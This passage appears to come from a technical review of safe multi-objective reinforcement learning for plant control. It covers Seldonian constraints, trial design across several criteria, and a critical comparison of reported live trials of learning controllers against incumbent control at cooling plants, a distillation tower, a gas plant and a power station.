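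The experiments provide better evidence. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grids in which a learner must reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. They varied the weights, the quality of the baseline and the number of recorded episodes, from 10 to 2,000. A run counted as a failure if the new policy took longer than the baseline or entered more pits. Optimising the weighted sum alone failed often, even with the most data. The multi-objective method kept its average failure rate below the permitted 10 per cent at every data size, although a larger ε led to more failures. A second method, which reweights old episodes and tests each objective separately, also kept its average below 10 per cent at every data size. An existing method for constrained learning from records failed often when data were scarce, at every setting they tried.

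Satija and colleagues also used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One objective was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given. When the weights counted only survival, the ordinary method raised the estimated survival score from 64.8 to 97.7 but roughly doubled the rare-treatment penalty, from 13.6 to 27.6. The multi-objective method scored 66.1 and 13.4, slightly better than the doctors on both. A survival score of 97.7 would mean that almost nobody died, which is a good reason to distrust the estimate. Equal weights satisfied both conditions even without the extra test, but the researchers describe such weights as rare and generally hard to find.

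Every extra objective is another ground on which the algorithm can reject a change. In tests on ten random grids, the methods could find improvements with up to 17 objectives, but beyond that, returning the baseline became the best choice.

### Conditions that the user writes

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define what counts as bad behaviour. They call their algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more measures $g_i$, each positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a failure probability for each. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

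$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

For the column, $g_1$ could be the increase in off-specification tonnes and $g_2$ the increase in valve reversals, with a stricter δ for whichever matters more. The earlier methods for safe policy improvement are special cases of this scheme in which the only bad behaviour is a lower return.

As in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the algorithm uses part of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. But here the candidate must pass a separate test for every $g_i$, and if it fails any, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) follows the same steps.

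Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person with diabetes. The controller chose insulin doses before meals, and a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

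They argue that a limit is easier to choose than a weight because it has familiar units. In a simulated hiring example, they wanted the average prediction error for two groups of applicants to differ by at most 0.1. The smallest penalty weight that achieved this was about 4.9, but finding it took 1,000 simulated data sets, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Similarly, a plant manager can judge a limit of 5 tonnes a day without knowing that the break-even weight is $260.

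Prinster and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that someone else trained. A plant that buys a trained controller could run the same kind of test on it, but a failed test wouldn't show how to fix the controller.

None of these methods protects a quantity that nobody thought to include. According to *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, system owners often don't discover that other measures matter until a learner has optimised the first one. The paper recommends tracking each objective separately, even when the learner receives only their sum.

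### What eight criteria do to a trial

Suppose a new controller is exactly equal to the incumbent on eight independent criteria. Each measured average has a 50 per cent chance of looking worse, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^8=99.6\%$$

A rule that the new controller's measured average must be at least as good on every criterion would reject an equally good controller 255 times out of 256. Each criterion therefore needs its own non-inferiority margin.

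Choosing those margins takes care, because the effect of a percentage margin depends on how engineers express the quantity. In the column example, the off-specification share rises from 1 to 2 per cent, so the on-specification share falls from 99 to 98 per cent. The new controller fails a 5 per cent margin on the off-specification share but passes the same margin on the on-specification share, which would allow almost six times as much off-specification product as the old controller makes.

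The single-criterion trial calculated earlier took 25 pairs of days, with a margin of 1 per cent and differences that vary by 2 per cent. If all eight criteria have similar margins and noise, a new controller that performs as well as the old one has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, but only a 17 per cent chance of passing all eight. Raising the chance of passing all eight to 80 per cent requires a 97.2 per cent chance on each, which doubles the length of the trial.

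The permitted error also matters. If managers want eight confidence limits that are all correct at once with 95 per cent probability, the simplest method is to divide δ by eight, giving each test 0.625 per cent. The cut-off then rises from 1.645 to 2.498 standard errors, and the number of pairs becomes

$$n=\frac{(2.498+0.842)^2\,2^2}{1^2}\approx 45$$

| Criteria | Error allowed per test | Chance that an equal controller passes | Trial length |
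|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 80% | 50 days |
| Eight | 0.625% | 80% on each, 17% on all | 90 days |
| Eight | 5% | 80% on all | 102 days |
| Eight | 0.625% | 80% on all | 156 days |

Managers don't always have to split δ. If they will install the controller only when it passes all eight tests, they can run each test at 5 per cent. A controller whose emissions are too high has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the emissions test, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being installed. Managers do have to split δ if they also want to rely on the eight separate limits, for example to tell a regulator how much emissions could have risen. Correlated criteria can shorten the trial, because a controller that passes one test is then more likely to pass another.

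Rare events take much longer to compare. Suppose the incumbent breaks a pressure limit once every 15 days on average, and the new controller is equally good. A trial to show that the new controller doesn't break the limit twice as often would need about 26 violations under each controller, which would take more than two years in total. That gives the new controller an 80 per cent chance of passing, and a controller that does break the limit twice as often a 5 per cent chance.

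Technology companies face a similar problem when they test product changes. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, separate a *goal* outcome to maximise from *guardrail* outcomes to protect. Each guardrail has its own tolerance, and the algorithm must keep the probability of returning a policy that breaks any of them below a chosen level. In the main term of their formula for exact limits, eight guardrails need 61 per cent more data than one. If the algorithm also chooses among 1,000 policies and corrects for all of them, it needs 3.6 times as much data as for one guardrail and one policy.

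Cho and colleagues' method avoids most of the second correction by adding random noise to the selection, so no single record has much influence on which policies it considers. On data about sending text messages, it found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives. But they assume that people are independent and that the experiment gives every treatment some minimum probability, and a column under fixed feedback meets neither condition.

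### The case for using money

A company's owners eventually combine throughput, energy and waste into one figure, its profit. Some researchers argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, though *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their position. Control engineers already build *performance functions*, curves that convert a quantity such as purity into profit or loss. When the value of one quantity depends on another, they can build a joint function of both.

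Pricing also avoids some bad decisions, such as rejecting a controller that saves $2,000 of feed a day because it uses $10 more steam. A strict no-loss test on steam would reject it, even though the reward already includes the cost of the steam. Managers often don't need an exact price. In the column example, they only have to decide whether a bad tonne costs more or less than $260.

The choice of prices still varies from company to company. In *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain*, Al-Hamadah and Patwardhan write that almost no universal standards exist for benchmarking the economics of advanced control. They offer a set of measures tailored to their employer, Saudi Aramco.

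Feed, product, steam and electricity have market prices, so throughput, yield and energy fit easily into a money reward. Carbon dioxide emissions fit too, if the plant pays for each tonne. A plant can price those quantities and set separate limits for the rest. The 102-day trial would take 84 days with one test for profit and three for other quantities.

Off-specification product is harder to price. Reprocessing has a known cost, but a third bad delivery might lose a customer, and a fixed price per tonne can't account for that risk. The grinding trial has a similar difficulty, because its more variable product size could have lowered the share of iron recovered downstream. A fall from 90 to 88 per cent would cancel the whole 2.3 per cent gain in throughput. Engineers would have to measure recovery to know whether it had fallen.

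Valve wear leads to a repair bill years later, and it is hard to tell how much of the bill one controller's extra movements caused. A plant can't trade a legal emissions limit or a pressure limit for profit, so a price is the wrong way to represent either.

Alarms and operator workload may be the hardest to price, because the plant is never billed for them. One extra alarm an hour does almost no harm, but twenty in a minute can hide the one that matters. A fixed price per alarm would give twenty in a minute the same total penalty as twenty spread over a day. If the extra work leads operators to switch the controller off, the plant also loses the throughput and steam savings that were counted in the controller's reward.

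## What have trials against existing plant control shown?

Developers have run learning controllers on cooling plants, a distillation tower, a gas plant, a coal-fired power station and a factory heating network. Most report that the learning controller performed better than the existing control, with energy savings of 9 to 21 per cent in the cooling trials. The evidence is uneven. The most careful comparison dates from 2022, and the largest claimed saving, 40 per cent, comes from a supplier and its customer. In Darmstadt, the learning controller performed worse than the existing control, according to results for five criteria that researchers published in 2026.

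### A win in simulation and a loss on the plant

The Darmstadt controller chooses one of three settings for each of four pieces of equipment: two units that generate heat and electricity, a boiler and a storage tank. Lademann and colleagues compare it with the old rule-based controller, first over 90 simulated days and then by running each controller live for three days.

| | Old rules, simulated | Learner, simulated | Old rules, live | Learner, live |
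|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

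In simulation, the learning controller cut operating cost by 18 per cent. On the real network, its cost was 4 per cent higher than the old controller's and its temperature shortfall was three times as large.

The learner's efficiency was about 72 per cent both in simulation and on the real network. It lost on this criterion in the live trial because the old rules scored five points higher there than in simulation. The simulator may have underestimated the old rules' efficiency, although the three live days also covered fewer conditions than the 90 simulated ones. Researchers had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and in a two-day check its energy totals were within 6 per cent of the measured ones. An error of that size is as large as the total benefit expected from many control projects.

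The live learner stayed within a 5 per cent tolerance on operating cost alone (8.6, against a limit of 8.3 × 1.05, or about 8.7), but not on the weighted reward it used in training, where its penalty was more than three times the incumbent's.

Three days is a very short trial. The researchers gave both controllers the same heat demand and production mode but couldn't give them the same starting state, so one run may have begun with more stored heat. Even if the controllers were equally good, a single pair of runs would favour the old rules half the time. The result is more a reason to doubt the simulator than a measurement of how much worse the learner is.

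That warning applies to other simulated savings. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports a simulation, set up with factory measurements, in which a learning controller used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller of the factory's compressed-air system. In Darmstadt, the cost comparison shifted by far more, 22 percentage points, between the simulator and the plant. The learning controller also ran the compressed-air system at a lower average pressure, so engineers might get part of the saving by lowering the installed controller's pressure setting.

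### Live savings reported in 2025

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports better live results. The controller learned from a commercial data centre's records, then set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that cool the server rooms, which amounts to 22 settings in a room with 11 units. Over 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, it reduced cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent without breaking a safety or operating limit.

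The records covered a narrow range of conditions, so Zhan and colleagues supplemented them with physical knowledge, such as which temperature sensors are near which cooling unit. They compared their method with other algorithms on a test installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit, because a production data centre can't tolerate violations.

Savings of this size may not require large changes in fan speed. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan that turns 5 per cent slower uses 14 per cent less power, and one that turns 7.5 per cent slower uses 21 per cent less. Zhan and colleagues write that most data centres still use separate PID loops, which operators tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating. Less conservative manual tuning might therefore have achieved some of the saving.

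Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learning controllers were running the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit washes the gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa, which supplies the controllers, claims that the unit uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needs much less manual intervention.

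The company calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is under way. It doesn't name the baseline or the period of comparison, which matters because any controller would need less steam if the plant treated less gas, or gas with less acid in it.

### Four years on the ENEOS tower

The Fadhili controllers use the same algorithm that Yokogawa had tested on ENEOS Materials' butadiene tower. For 35 days from 17 January 2022, the learning controller moved the two valves that operators had been adjusting by hand. Control Global reports that the operators never took over during that run and that the tower made no off-specification product.

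In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could switch off the learning controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The product was fine, but the run might have ended early if nobody had answered the phone.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. The companies claimed a 40 per cent reduction in steam compared with manual control. A footnote limits this to the steam that operators had used to hold the liquid level. If that was a fifth of the tower's steam, the total saving would be 8 per cent. Later accounts, including Control Global's, give the 40 per cent without this restriction. The announcement also doesn't specify which period of manual operation was used for comparison, although the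 outside temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year and the tower runs partly on waste heat.

The companies' accounts differ on whether one controller produced the whole year's results. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown in which engineers modified the plant. Yokogawa's later case study says a new, more stable version started in April 2022 after a shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, most of the year's results came from a different controller than the one tested in the 35-day run.

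ENEOS says the controller has run for more than four years. Operators can switch it off at any time and have kept using it, which is good evidence that it performs acceptably. This is much weaker evidence about learning controllers in general, because ENEOS chose a task that conventional control had failed to automate. The company said it didn't want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well.

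### Alternate days in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the most careful of these comparisons. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a learning controller called BCOOLER at two sites. One was a plant that chills water to cool several university buildings, and the other served a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The existing controller at each site was a rule-based one from Trane.

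BCOOLER and the existing controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Two hours may be too short if walls and floors hold heat for longer, since one controller could leave heat for the other to remove.

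BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the existing controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex, and it kept measurements within their limits about as often. Luo and colleagues don't give a margin of error. Three months contain about 45 pairs of days, so if the saving had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across pairs, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The true saving at the university would then be roughly 6 to 12 per cent.

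The saving might be smaller over a whole year, because BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low loads, and the trials covered the change between warmer and cooler seasons. Its advantage grew during the trials, but Luo and colleagues say that more favorable weather and software fixes, as well as learning, may explain the growth.

BCOOLER did keep learning on the live plant. The team retrained its neural networks every day, and 5 per cent of BCOOLER's decisions were exploratory. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. If each experiment used 20 per cent more energy for five minutes, together they would add 1 per cent to the day's energy use. The 9 and 13 per cent savings should already account for this extra energy, because the experiments took place on days when BCOOLER controlled the plant.

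*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Earlier live tests in buildings were smaller. The ones Luo and colleagues cite covered one office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

### Google's data centres and a coal plant

BCOOLER grew out of work on Google's own data centres, which is harder to assess. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says Google reportedly cut cooling energy by 40 per cent using a neural network's recommendations, but that the claim later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The economics survey doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that they use it. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google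 or DeepMind, do call BCOOLER's core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, which supports calling that system reinforcement learning but doesn't verify the 40 per cent saving.

*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a model predictive controller that cooled a large commercial data centre. It learned a simple linear model of the building through limited random experiments on the live plant, without the neural networks used in most of these trials. Researchers compared it with local PID control.

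Operators at the Nanning power station in China adjusted a coal-fired unit on the advice of a system called DeepThermal. *DeepThermal* (2021) reports tests of 1 to 1.5 hours at three levels of power output. The largest increases in combustion efficiency from the initial value were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent, reached within about an hour.

Reporting the highest point after the start favours the new controller. Suppose efficiency readings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an hour contains 12 independent readings. Even if the advice did nothing, the highest reading would exceed the initial one by 0.33 on average. The researchers also found less unburnt carbon in the ash and cooler exhaust gas. Both results are encouraging, but they aren't independent confirmation, because engineers commonly calculate combustion efficiency from such measurements. The developers say they have deployed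 the system at four large coal-fired plants.

### The live trials side by side

| Plant and year of report | Incumbent | What the learner could adjust | Length and design | Reported result | Protection and interventions | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt research factory, 2026 | Rule-based controller | Settings of four heating and storage units | 3 days each, same demand, different starting states | Cost 4% higher, larger temperature shortfall | Minimum run times, automatic return to old rules | Researchers |
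| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 (supplier claim) | Not stated | Acid gas removal unit | Not stated, evaluation continuing | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Tests in a simulator, existing safety functions | Supplier |
| Commercial data centre, 2025 | Existing cooling control (hand-tuned PID is the industry norm) | Fan speeds and water valves | 2,000 hours of short and long experiments | 14–21% less cooling energy, no violations | Penalties in the reward for high temperatures | Developers |
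| ENEOS butadiene tower, 2022–23 (supplier and customer claim) | Operators, after PID and APC had failed | Two valves | 35 days, then most of a year, against earlier manual control | 40% less of the steam used to hold the level | Fixed limits, interlocks, operator stop, no takeover in 35 days | Supplier and customer |
| University and mixed-use complex, 2022 | Rule-based controllers, tuned beforehand | 12 setpoints and on/off choices | 3 months each, alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | Action limits, automatic and manual return to incumbent | Developers and the incumbent's supplier |
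| Nanning power station, 2021 | Operators | Advice on dozens of settings | 1–1.5 hours, before and after | Efficiency up by at most 0.31–0.52% | Operators carried out the advice | Developers |

Everyone who measured a result had helped to build, sell or install the new controller. The BCOOLER trials had a partial check against bias, because Trane also supplied the controller that performed worse.

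### Safeguards instead of guarantees

No trial in the table is known to have used a formal guarantee of performance relative to the existing controller. The developers relied on practical safeguards. BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions, and it discarded any action that its networks predicted would break one of 24 limits on measurements. The existing controller took over if no permitted action remained, or if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount. Trane and the developers could also switch BCOOLER off at any time if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

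As in Darmstadt, the automatic triggers didn't respond to wasted energy, but alternating the learner with the existing controller limited how much could be wasted. A learner that uses 10 per cent more energy on its own days raises the combined total by 5 per cent, which is just within a 5 per cent tolerance.

The building managers informally expected BCOOLER to match the existing controller within a few weeks. A learner that runs on alternate days for three weeks makes about 3,000 decisions, far too few for a useful SPIBB certificate.

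Data from the existing controller was of little use for training because that controller followed fixed rules and many of its settings never changed. Neural networks trained on this data often predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather, without using the controller's actions at all. The team eventually trained BCOOLER only on data from days when it was in control, even though the team had about ten times as much data from the existing controller.

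Other developers avoided learning on the plant. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) warns that a policy learned online could breach service requirements or let equipment overheat, so the company trained its controller in a simulator. Lademann and colleagues plan to investigate learning from records. They think learning on the real Darmstadt network is also feasible, but say it needs methods that explore safely and learn from little data.

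### How good was the incumbent?

Engineers tuned Trane's rule-based controllers while preparing the buildings for BCOOLER. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more against an average chiller plant. That is probably right, but tuning the existing controller would achieve the extra saving without BCOOLER. Suppose a neglected controller uses 100 units of energy a day, or 93 after tuning, and a learner uses 85. The learner saves 15 per cent compared with the neglected controller and 8.6 per cent compared with the tuned one. A company that can afford the tuning should use the 8.6 per cent figure when deciding whether to install the learner.

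The existing controller, though tuned, missed some easy energy savings. It used a fixed temperature setpoint for the water that carries heat away from the chillers. BCOOLER often chose a lower setpoint, which saved more energy in the chillers than it added in the cooling towers. Engineers could write a rule that varies this setpoint with the weather.

BCOOLER also compensated for sensors that had drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. Recalibrating the sensors could have given the existing controller the same advantage.

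Some of the bias favored the incumbent. Early in the trials, the limits prevented BCOOLER from taking actions that the incumbent was taking, and the team relaxed them only after comparing the two controllers' decisions. The developers also used expert knowledge and past data to write rules that set the number of running chillers. The trials were too short to test BCOOLER without individual components, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from learning and how much from those rules.

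The ENEOS trial compared the controller with operators of varying skill. If the best operator already used 30 per cent less steam to hold the level than the average one, better training could have achieved most of the reported 40 per cent reduction.

### Unfavourable results

The Darmstadt researchers published their poor result and the data behind it. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains results from simulations and real experiments with the learning controller, a model predictive controller and a market-based controller on the same network. Other researchers can therefore check the calculations and compare the learning controller with alternatives to the old rules.

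A research factory has less reason than a supplier to keep a failure private. When companies announce only their better results, the public record can overstate the saving even if every announcement is honest. Suppose a new controller truly saves 3 per cent, each trial measures the saving with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and companies announce only results above 5 per cent. They would announce about a quarter of trials, with an average saving of 6.8 per cent, more than twice the true figure.
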